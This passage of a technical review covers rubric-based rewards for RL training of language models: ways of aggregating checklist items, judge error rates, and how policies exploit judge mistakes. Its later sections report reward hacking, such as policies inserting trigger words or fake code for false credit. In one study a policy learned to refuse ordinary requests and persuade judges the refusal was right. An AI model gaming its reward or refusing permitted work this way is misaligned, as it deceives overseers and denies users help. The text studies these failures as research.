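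The main weakness of the all-or-nothing reward is that it is often zero for every response in a group. If the policy meets each of ten items 80% of the time, independently, only about 11% of responses meet all ten. About 40% of groups of eight then contain no such response and provide no training signal for GRPO. Items the policy can't meet make this much worse. In *RuACT*'s medical training with a 4-billion-parameter model, the policy couldn't meet the item in 25% of prompt-item pairs. If those items were spread at random, about 95% of ten-item checklists would contain at least one, and every response to those prompts would score zero. Llama 4 Maverick avoided this because it met every item on about half of the benchmark before training.

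### Blocks of items that must hold together

A compromise is to apply the strict rule to parts of the checklist. ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, divides each checklist into two to five blocks. For clinical triage, the blocks cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A block earns the combined weight of its items only if the response meets all of them:

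reward = sum of the weights of the completed blocks / total weight

If A and B form one block in the running example and C and D form another, Response 1 scores 0.2 because it meets A but misses B, which loses all 8 points for that block and leaves only the 2 points for C and D. Response 2 meets both A and B and scores 0.8.

This makes the policy's gain from improving on one item depend on the rest of the block. If verdicts are independent, the gain is proportional to the probability that the response meets all the other items. Improving on an easy item therefore adds almost nothing when the policy usually fails other items in the block, but meeting the last missing item earns the whole block's reward. ProRubric also rewrites each block as one description ending in a *failure clause*, a condition (such as delaying urgent care) that makes the block fail whatever else the response contains.

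The table extends the earlier comparison of explicit and implicit aggregation, in which the untrained model scored 26.6 and 54.1.

| Reward | Items specific to the conversation | Physicians' consensus items |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Blocks, items in their original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each block | 35.1 | 36.3 |
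| ProRubric with the whole checklist as one block | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping items into blocks recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus items without any change to the wording. Strictness may not be the reason, because partial credit worked about as well. In practice, the judge reads a whole block and gives one verdict, instead of giving separate verdicts for a program to multiply. The benefit may come from judging related items together, as in implicit aggregation, which did about as well as ProRubric.

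The sparse signal hurt the single-block version. In about two-thirds of its groups, all responses received the same reward, and it scored lower on the conversation-specific items. With several blocks, a response can still make up for failing one by completing another, and even ProRubric ended far below the untrained model on the consensus items.

### Vetoes and diminishing returns

A *veto* applies the strict rule only to chosen items. The other items still earn partial credit, but one violation cancels it. In *CARE* (2026), the vetoes are items added to stop reward hacking:

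reward = weighted sum × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ

Each *r* is 1 if the response respects the veto item and 0 if not. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a veto for pitfalls. If the judge confirms a pitfall, the response loses both its checklist points and its credit for a correct final answer.

A veto on one response changes the advantages of every response in the group. Suppose Response 2, the best in the running example, triggers a veto. The rewards become 0.7, 0, 0.6 and 0.5, and the advantages 0.93, −1.67, 0.56 and 0.19. Training now makes Response 4 more likely, although it meets only item A, and the gap between Responses 1 and 4 shrinks from 1.79 to 0.74. This is a reasonable trade-off for removing a serious fault, but if the judge made a mistake, training most strongly discourages the best response. The formula also works properly only when the reward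 can't be negative. With subtracted penalties, a veto would raise a score of −0.2 to zero.

There is little evidence that vetoes themselves help. *CARE* mentions earlier successes with similar rewards, including the training method behind Rubicon-Preview, an open model with 30 billion parameters. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* found that Rubicon-Preview did better than its starting model on several open-ended tests, especially Arena-Hard, but worse on the instruction-following tests IFEval and IFBench. Many things changed between the two models, so neither result can be attributed to the veto.

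*Diminishing returns* are a milder way to discourage a model from collecting easy points. For example, the reward could use the square root of the points in each category. Nine one-point style items would then earn 3 in total, with 1 for the first and 0.17 for the ninth. This weakens the incentive to add one more easy item, but a response can still miss an essential item and earn the points for the others.

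The curve has to apply to a category total or to soft scores, because a yes-or-no verdict has only two values and applying a curve to it just changes the item's weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) applies a curve to each item's score before adding them up, and treats the choice of curve as separate from the choice of weights.

### Essential items with programmatic checks

A strict rule is safer when the verdicts behind it are reliable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, combine essential items with programmatic checks in a method called RLR³. They work at Huawei on models that answer questions about images. Each item is either essential or additional, and the reward is

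reward = content mask × format mask × weighted sum

The content mask is 0 if the response fails any essential item (scores below 0.5) or only partly meets two or more of them, so additional items count only once the response has passed the essential ones. The format mask is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages.

Where possible, a program decides whether the response meets an item. A language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a coordinate, and the program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model receives neither the correct value nor the image, so it can't supply an answer that the response didn't give. In the data Yu and colleagues used to train this model, programs checked 61% of the items and a language model judged the rest.

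To test the checks, the researchers wrote 1,000 faulty responses, such as ones with no final answer or ones designed to fool the judge. For responses with no final answer, the system wrongly gave credit on 11.5% of the items when it used the programs, compared with 15.1% when a language model judged everything. For responses designed to fool the judge, the rates were 18.0% and 21.2%. Accuracy on ordinary responses was almost the same with and without the programs. The programs reduce errors but still leave many, because a language model has to extract the value.

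RLR³ also stretches scores that are close together. Suppose three responses score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 on how closely they match a reference text, all above the passing threshold. The method changes these to 0.5, 0.75 and 1 so that GRPO can distinguish them more easily. Any score below 1 then counts as partly met, so under the content mask, a response slightly behind the best one on two essential items of this kind gets no reward.

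Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on each of three datasets and compared RLR³ with a reward for the final answer alone. RLR³ averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for the answer-only reward and 73.5 for the untrained model. The main experiments include no run without the mask, so they don't separate its effect from those of the additional items, the stretching and the programs.

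### Items that depend on other items

A veto makes the whole reward depend on an essential item, but often only a few other items depend on it. The bicarbonate checklist from the first section gives 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents and 4 for explaining why the first correction is only partial. The explanation has little value if the response recommends the wrong dose, but a simple sum still awards the 4 points for it.

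*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this *false credit propagation*. It can happen even when the judge is right about every item, because the mistake is counting an item whose prerequisite failed. Penalties can go wrong in the same way. For example, a response may lose points for leaving out a medical disclaimer when it gave no medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, represents the checklist as a graph. A language model reads the prompt and the checklist before training and draws an arrow from each condition to the items that depend on it. Every arrow has a *retention factor* λ, the share of the dependent item's credit that remains if the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the condition determines whether the item applies at all. GEAR then works through the graph from the conditions to the items that depend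 on them. If *p* is the judge's probability for an item, and *c* is the adjusted probability of its condition, the item's adjusted probability is

q = p × (c + (1 − c) × λ)

An item with several conditions has one such factor per condition. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with *q* in place of the verdicts.

Suppose the explanation has *p* = 0.9 and the correct dose is a strong prerequisite. If the judge gives the dose a probability of 0.95, *q* is 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.864, and the explanation keeps almost all its credit. If the judge gives the dose only 0.1, *q* falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.252, and the explanation is worth 1.0 point instead of 3.6.

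Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, three times for each reward, and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. A larger judge than the one used in training graded the results. *Hard gating* uses the same graph but removes all of an item's credit when a condition fails.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
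| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

GEAR scored 6 to 7 points higher than the plain sum, while hard gating scored lower than the sum. The correct arrows matter, since randomly rearranging them brought the score slightly below the sum's on the medical test. GEAR still led by 5.4 to 6.3 points when other evaluators graded the same policies with each benchmark's own procedure. But much of the gain may come from making the conditions explicit. When Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the items themselves and kept the plain sum, the average over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than halfway to GEAR's 73.3.

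They also measured how much credit went to items whose conditions failed. It fell from 0.092 of the available points per case with the sum to 0.003 with GEAR. An item with one failed strong prerequisite keeps at least 20% of its credit, so such a large drop means that most of these cases involved items that didn't apply or had several failed conditions. GEAR also removed a lot of legitimate credit. When the judge accepted both an item and its condition, the item kept on average only 27% of its score, compared with 19% under hard gating. On 300 cases that people had labeled, GEAR preserved 65%.

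The graph can also be wrong. Two people checked 180 of its arrows and accepted 92%, but they didn't look for missing arrows. GEAR can only lower an item's credit, so it can't represent alternatives, where meeting either of two items is enough.

### Inferring quality from the whole pattern

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a statistical model from educational testing. An exam can estimate a student's ability from which questions the student got right, instead of adding up points. Their *Rubric Response Theory*, or RRT, does the same for a response. It assumes that each response has a single quality *z*, and that each item has a *difficulty* *b* and a *discrimination* *a*. The probability that a response meets the item is

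P = F(a × (z − b))

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A response whose quality equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting the item, and the chance rises more steeply around that point when the item's discrimination is higher.

The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts, given a bell-shaped prior centered on zero. A small network predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from its text and the prompt. During training, RRT alternates between estimating the responses' qualities and adjusting the network to fit the new verdicts. The reward does not use the written weights, which indicate how much each item should matter. RRT instead measures how informative the item's verdict is about quality.

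#### Why the choice of curve matters

RRT can separate responses with equal totals, but only with the right curve. If the prior has variance 1, the best estimate of *z* satisfies

z = sum over items of a × s × (v − P)

where *s* is the slope of F at that point divided by P(1 − P). The *logistic* curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), has *s* = 1 everywhere. Moving the terms with P to the left gives

z + sum of a × P = sum of a × v

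The left side rises with *z* and doesn't depend on the verdicts, so the estimate depends only on the sum of *a* × *v*. If all items have the same discrimination, the estimate depends only on the number of items met, so two responses that meet the same number always tie, however difficult those items were.

RRT instead uses the cumulative *normal* curve. With this curve, *s* is smallest when quality matches difficulty and increases as the difference between them grows, so surprising verdicts count more. The table shows two items with discrimination 1 and two responses that each meet one of them.

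| Difficulties | Curve | Meets only the easier item | Meets only the harder item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0 and 2 | Normal | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| −2 and 0 | Logistic | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| −2 and 0 | Normal | −0.43 | −0.62 |

With difficulties 0 and 2, meeting the hard item is surprising and raises a response's estimate. If the difficulties are −2 and 0, the estimate falls when a response misses the very easy item, because that miss is the surprising result. RRT therefore doesn't simply give more reward for meeting hard items. On real verdicts with equal discriminations, the normal curve separated 83% of the pairs with equal totals on medical questions and 39% on science questions, while the logistic curve separated none.

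Yazdani and colleagues also prove that, if the model is right, no fixed set of weights is best at detecting small differences in quality at every quality level, unless all items have the same difficulty and discrimination.

#### Results and judging costs

The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of checklists. The model trained with RRT met 1.7 percentage points more items on average than one trained with GRPO on the weighted sum, and 0.8 points more than one trained with POW3R. RRT's difference from the weighted sum was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain may be partly chance. But RRT produced shorter answers with all three models on every dataset.

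RRT can also reduce the number of items the judge must check, because an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the response's quality. After each round of verdicts, the method updates its estimates and picks the most informative remaining item for the group. With half of the items judged, the policy trained with RRT came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every item judged, while GRPO with a random half lost 2.3 points. On the medical and science data, RRT's selection halved the judging time and shortened a training step by about a quarter. This reduction is a stronger practical result than the gain in quality, although it also rests on single runs with one policy.

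RRT assumes that all items measure the same quality and that, once the quality is known, the verdicts are independent. A checklist with items for both completeness and brevity violates the first assumption, because improving on one item can make the other harder to meet. Overlapping items violate the second, so RRT counts the same evidence twice.

A further test raises doubts about how much RRT adds. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the rest. RRT was better than a plain average of the other verdicts at predicting which items responses would meet. But it was no better than the average at predicting which responses would meet a given item, and GRPO depends on that kind of comparison between responses.

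Emphasizing surprising verdicts is also risky, because a false yes on a hard item can raise the estimate a lot. When Yazdani and colleagues added artificial errors to the verdicts, RRT preserved the correct advantages better than an unweighted average if the errors affected only some items. The average did slightly better if the judge was more lenient toward longer responses, or if errors affected all items equally. RRT also allows a response to make up for failing one item by meeting another. Meeting an additional item always raises the estimate, and a safety requirement can count for little if its discrimination is low.

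### Sparse rewards and trade-offs between items

The more strictly a rule prevents trade-offs, the less a policy that isn't yet close to succeeding can learn from it. The table shows the scores of the four responses from the running example under several rules. B is the essential item in the veto rule and a strong prerequisite of C in the dependency rule.

| Rule | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
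|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto if B is missing | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| C depends on B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

All-or-nothing scoring gives the policy no training signal here. The veto trains the policy to meet B, but only because Response 2 happened to do so, and it gives the other three responses the same score. The dependency removes most of Response 1's credit for C and keeps the rest of the ranking, but it would not stop a response from earning credit on unrelated items instead of B.

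This helps explain why strict rules did better in one experiment and worse in another. He and colleagues started with a model that often met every item, used a judge trained on human verdicts, and counted only complete success in their tests. Lv and colleagues used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge and tests that give partial credit, and hard gating scored lower than summing the items. A strict rule seems most useful for a few items that the policy already meets some of the time and that the judge, or preferably a program, can check reliably.

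Mixing a strict all-or-nothing reward with a fractional one should in theory provide a training signal even when no response in a group meets every item. The strict part is then zero for all of them, and GRPO ranks them by the fraction of items met. A response that meets every item receives a large bonus. But this mixture did poorly in two of the three categories of He and colleagues' benchmark, so the theoretical advantage still needs a careful test with repeated runs.

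## How training exploits the judge's mistakes

Every rule for combining items uses the judge's verdicts without correcting them. When the judge wrongly says yes, training reinforces the text that got the yes, and the mistake can become more common. The size of this effect depends on how often the judge is wrong and on whether the policy can learn what triggers the judge's mistakes.

### Error rates of judge models

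Before training anything, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often different judge models make mistakes. They had an untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and each judge gave a verdict on every checklist item. A panel of three stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also judged every item, and its majority vote counted as correct. A false yes is an item that the judge accepted and the panel rejected, and a false no is the reverse. The table shows both as percentages of all verdicts.

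| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False yes, medical | False yes, science | False no, medical | False no, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
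| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of items, so the best judges in the table are not far below the highest agreement possible on this test. The weaker judges differ from the panel mainly by giving more false yeses. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest, gives fewer false noes than GPT-5.

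A yes from the judge is less trustworthy than percentages of all verdicts suggest, because the untrained policy met only a minority of the items. If its responses met 30% of the items, GPT-4o-mini correctly said yes on about 23% of the medical items and wrongly on about 10%, so roughly three in ten of its yeses were false. The same calculation for science gives more than four in ten.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using other prompts and responses. Panel members had macro-F1 scores between 0.794 and 0.813. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the panel, scoring about 0.80 in both fields. GPT-4o-mini was only 4 to 6 points behind, with 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science. The experts may therefore have agreed with GPT-4o-mini on some of the verdicts that the table counts as errors.

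### Random errors and errors the policy can learn

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in training rewards and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors.

An error is random if its probability doesn't depend on how the response is written. Let *a* be the probability of a false yes when a response misses an item, and *b* the probability of a false no when it meets the item. The average verdict is *a* for responses that miss the item and 1 − *b* for those that meet it. The difference between them is

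J = 1 − a − b

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant *a*, so on average the item pushes the policy in the right direction with *J* times its normal strength. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. For GPT-4o-mini on medical items, again assuming that responses meet 30% of them, *a* is about 0.15, *b* is about 0.23 and *J* is about 0.63. On a checklist, random error therefore acts like a lower weight on the items that the judge grades less accurately. This slows training but reverses its direction only if *J* is negative.

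Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) randomly changed the results of unit tests during training on programming tasks. With false yeses and false noes both at 5%, the policy's best average test score was 0.892. The best score was 0.869 with both at 30% and 0.851 with both at 40%. It dropped more sharply, to 0.781, when both reached 50% and the reward carried no information. All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

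Errors that depend on the text are more dangerous. In the running example, items A, B, C and D have weights 5, 3, 1 and 1. Suppose that mentioning "clinical guidelines" raises the probability of a false yes on item B from 5% to 60%. The phrase then adds 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 to the average reward of a response that misses B, which is more than the 0.1 for clear headings. Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove this bonus, because some responses contain the phrase and others don't. As training makes the phrase more common, the judge's false-yes rate on B rises from near 5% toward 60%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

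False noes that depend on the text do less damage than false yeses, which let a policy earn credit without meeting the item. The policy can learn to avoid these false noes, but it still has to meet the item to earn the credit.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference on arithmetic problems, where they could plant errors in an otherwise perfect checking program. When the program rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. This delayed its progress but didn't stop it. When the program accepted any response containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" earned a false yes, and 0.6% when "python" did. With "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and improvement stopped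 once almost every response earned the reward. With "python", it learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test by Egashira and colleagues, the program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted only those on one side of the right answer, it initially gave fewer false yeses, but training produced a worse policy, probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in the same direction. A table of a judge's errors on an untrained model's responses therefore can't show how training with that judge will turn out.

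### The exploitation rate

In their main experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the judge's errors during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another, with otherwise identical settings. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel both graded the policy's responses to 300 held-out prompts.

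To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, they looked at items that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had rejected at the checkpoint before. The *exploitation rate* is

weight of newly accepted items that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly accepted items

Suppose the judge accepts only item A at one checkpoint and all four items at the next. The policy has earned 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 new points. If all three panel models reject item B, the exploitation rate is 3/5 = 60%. If even one of them accepts B, the rate is zero, so the measure tends to underestimate false credit.

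| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new credit was for checklist items that no panel member thought it had met. The panel's score for this policy rose from 24.6% to 37.9% at step 350, then fell to 36.0% by step 450.

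The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at misleading the judge. Once the policy has learned most of what it can, it earns less genuine new credit, so random changes in the judge's verdicts make up a larger share of all new credit. An item that loses a false yes and later regains it also counts as new again. But random changes wouldn't explain why the training judge's score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off.

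HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, gives another view of the medical runs:

| Training judge | Untrained | Best checkpoint | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.4% | 29.3% (step 200) | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.4% | 31.9% (step 350) | 31.6% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200 but still finished well above the untrained model. In this experiment, the weaker judge's mistakes limited the improvement and later reversed some of it.

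Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger models reached higher panel scores. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

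Other experiments make it less likely that the result was an accident of a few runs. In *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard rose to 72% while the stronger judge's score was falling. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Smaller policies received more false credit in medicine. Late in training, the rate was 47.1% with 4 billion parameters and 57.6% with 1.7 billion, compared with about 40% for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

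Researchers at Scale AI worked on both of these papers, but Fan and Yoon (2026), at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, report a similar divergence in *MetaRubric*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench conversations, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

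### Three kinds of false yes

To find out why the training judges gave false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases from their four main runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the item and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then described the mistake in one sentence. A smaller model sorted the sentences into three types.

One item in their data requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (a thinning of the blood). A judge could wrongly accept this item in each of the three ways:

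- **Partly met items, 36.0% of cases.** The response says that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but leaves out the thinning of the blood. The judge accepts one part of the requirement as the whole.
- **Implied content, 34.6%.** The response says that a mild fall in hemoglobin is normal in pregnancy. The judge works out the reason for itself and gives credit as if the response had stated it.
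- **Loose matches, 29.4%.** The response says that pregnancy affects the blood and circulation. The judge checks that the topic is right, not that the response makes the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but each of the three types made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges. These shares also changed little during training and differed little between the two fields. So the policy seems to have caused more of the kinds of mistakes that judges already make, rather than new kinds.

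Items with several parts may cause more of the mistakes than the 36.0% classed as partly met. The second type includes responses that make the main claim but leave out a required reason, contrast or qualification. These responses make up 16.6% of all cases and could just as well be classed as partly met, which would raise that category to more than half. The judges made these mistakes even though they were instructed to answer yes only if the response met every part of an item. The exact shares are less certain than the general pattern because models did all the sorting and GPT-5.4 was also on the panel that defined the errors.

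### Credit for missing content

Fan and Yoon studied an extreme case they call *Vacuous Credit*, in which the judge marks an item as met although the required information or action is completely absent. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent (a tube that keeps an artery open) and whether the schedule varies by region. One item requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the item as met.

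The researchers tested how much the judge's yes depends on the required content, using 1,000 training responses that had each earned credit for a particular checklist item. GPT-5.5 edited each response in two ways, once to remove everything that met the item but keep the generic statements, and once to remove the generic statements but keep the required content. The table shows how often the judge still accepted the item.

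| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the content that the item asked for lowered GPT-4o-mini's acceptance by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was 25 points. These figures are much higher than the false-yes rates in the first table because the test started with items that the judge had already accepted, in responses written by a policy in training. Some of those responses may never have contained the required content, so the judge would still wrongly accept them after the deletion. The result also depends on whether GPT-5.5 removed all the relevant content.

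A single false yes can make a weak response's advantage positive and a correctly graded response's advantage negative, as the first section showed. If the misjudged item has a share δ of the total weight and the group has *G* responses, the false yes raises one response's reward by δ and the group mean by δ / G. Relative to the mean, that response gains δ(1 − 1/G) and every other response loses δ / G.

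In the running example, δ is 0.3 for a false yes on item B and the group has four responses, so the response with the false yes gains 0.225 and each of the others loses 0.075. In a group of 16, that response would gain 0.28 and the others would lose only about 0.02 each. Larger groups therefore reduce the loss to correctly graded responses without reducing the reward for the mistake. Fan and Yoon report that removing a single award for missing content can reverse the sign of an advantage in groups recorded during their training.

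If the judge wrongly answers yes for every response that lacks the content, the item behaves like a saturated one. A response that asks where the patient lives gets the same credit as one that doesn't, so the item doesn't train the policy to ask.

### Stronger judges

Of the remedies, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge has the best evidence from training. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, it greatly reduced false credit and raised the final HealthBench score by about 4 points. But even with the stronger judge, the panel unanimously rejected at least 15% of the new credit throughout training. An accurate judge also can't prevent answers from getting worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover.

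Cost is the main reason to use a weaker judge. The reference judge in *Rubric Dropout* costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, and training requires verdicts on every sampled response.

A larger judge isn't necessarily harder to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which judges compared responses with a reference answer. Each response was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase and contained no answer. On average, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 80.6% of them and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 66.8%, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, accepted 6.0%. When a policy trained with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of its outputs became one such phrase.

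Developers can retrain a judge to reject the tricks they know about. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which this retraining reduced the average number of false yeses in a training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that got a yes from the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### Judges that reason first

GPT-OSS-120B reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o-mini doesn't, so the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues can't show whether the reasoning made the difference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning more directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using judges that gave each response one overall score from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models as judges to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning, as they had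 learned to do from the reference judge. The researchers then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up with high scores from that judge and falling scores from the reference judge. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a checklist for each prompt raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7, out of a perfect 100, but did not prevent the fall.

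The reference judge's scores kept rising for policies trained with reasoning judges. Even a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced policies that the reference judge rated highly, though its agreement of 85.9 was lower than that of the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning. Policies exploited judges more when the judges wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning than when they wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results. Judges that developed their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, without examples from the reference judge, did not prevent reward hacking.

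The best-scoring policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that persuaded the judge the refusal was right. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers checked. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. The policy also won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

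Reasoning made the training judge harder to exploit in simple ways, but the policy eventually found a method that worked on the training judge, the reference judge and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model that had no part in the training. The same problem could affect any experiment that measures reward hacking with a stronger model, including those on checklist rewards. If the reference judge accepts the same trick as the training judge, the measured false credit will be low even though the policy is exploiting both.

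Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong training judge. Their policies showed no sign of such a collapse on HealthBench, but the medical runs lasted only about 475 steps. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the reference judge's scores began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The two setups differ too much to compare step counts directly, but longer training with the stronger judge might have produced a different result.

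### Splitting items with several parts

If judges pass an item when a response meets only part of it, it is natural to write a separate item for each part. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends this in its guidelines. In one example, an item requires a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and to mention that he served two terms. The guidelines split it into two items.

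Suppose the original item is worth 2 points and a response names only Washington. A judge that accepts partial answers gives it 2 points, while a strict judge gives it none. After the split, both give it 1 point. Splitting therefore reduces false credit from a lenient judge but adds partial credit that a strict judge would have withheld.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how checklist items with several parts affect scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with checklists written by physicians. They split these items, divided each item's points equally among its parts and graded the same responses again. In the affected conversations, splitting items that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points. Splitting items that required "at least one of the following" lowered them by 8.4 points with one grader and 15.9 with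 another. Splitting both kinds did not change the ranking of six models.

If the graders had often accepted partial answers to "all of the following" items, splitting those items would have lowered scores. Scores rose instead, which suggests that these graders were mostly strict when an item said every part was necessary. Clearer wording might therefore prevent some false credit without splitting. However, none of the responses came from a policy trained against the grader, so the test doesn't show how strict the graders would be with such a policy's responses.

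Checklist items that ask for "at least one" example are better left whole in a training reward. Splitting such an item into a separate question for each example means a response must include all of them to earn full credit, when one good example was enough before. This rewards the policy for padding its answers.

Dixit and Hosseini changed only the grading and trained no models. The closest evidence from training is against splitting items, since ProRubric, which had the judge assess several related items together, did better than separate scoring. Splitting also doesn't stop the judge from accepting loose matches or content it only infers. It isn't easy to automate either, as five models agreed poorly on which items were at fault, and the share they flagged for combining several requirements ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%.

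### Checking for the required content

Fan and Yoon tried to prevent credit for missing content by having the judge answer three questions about each item instead of one. *Satisfaction* is whether the response meets the requirement. *Coverage* is whether the required information or action is in the response at all. *Support* is whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, and the item earns the lowest of the three:

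item credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

In the stent example, a judge might give a satisfaction score of 0.9 because the response discusses regional differences. If the judge also gives a coverage score of 0 because the response never asks where the patient lives, the item earns nothing. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because a response that states the wrong sample size for a study covers the topic but fails on satisfaction.

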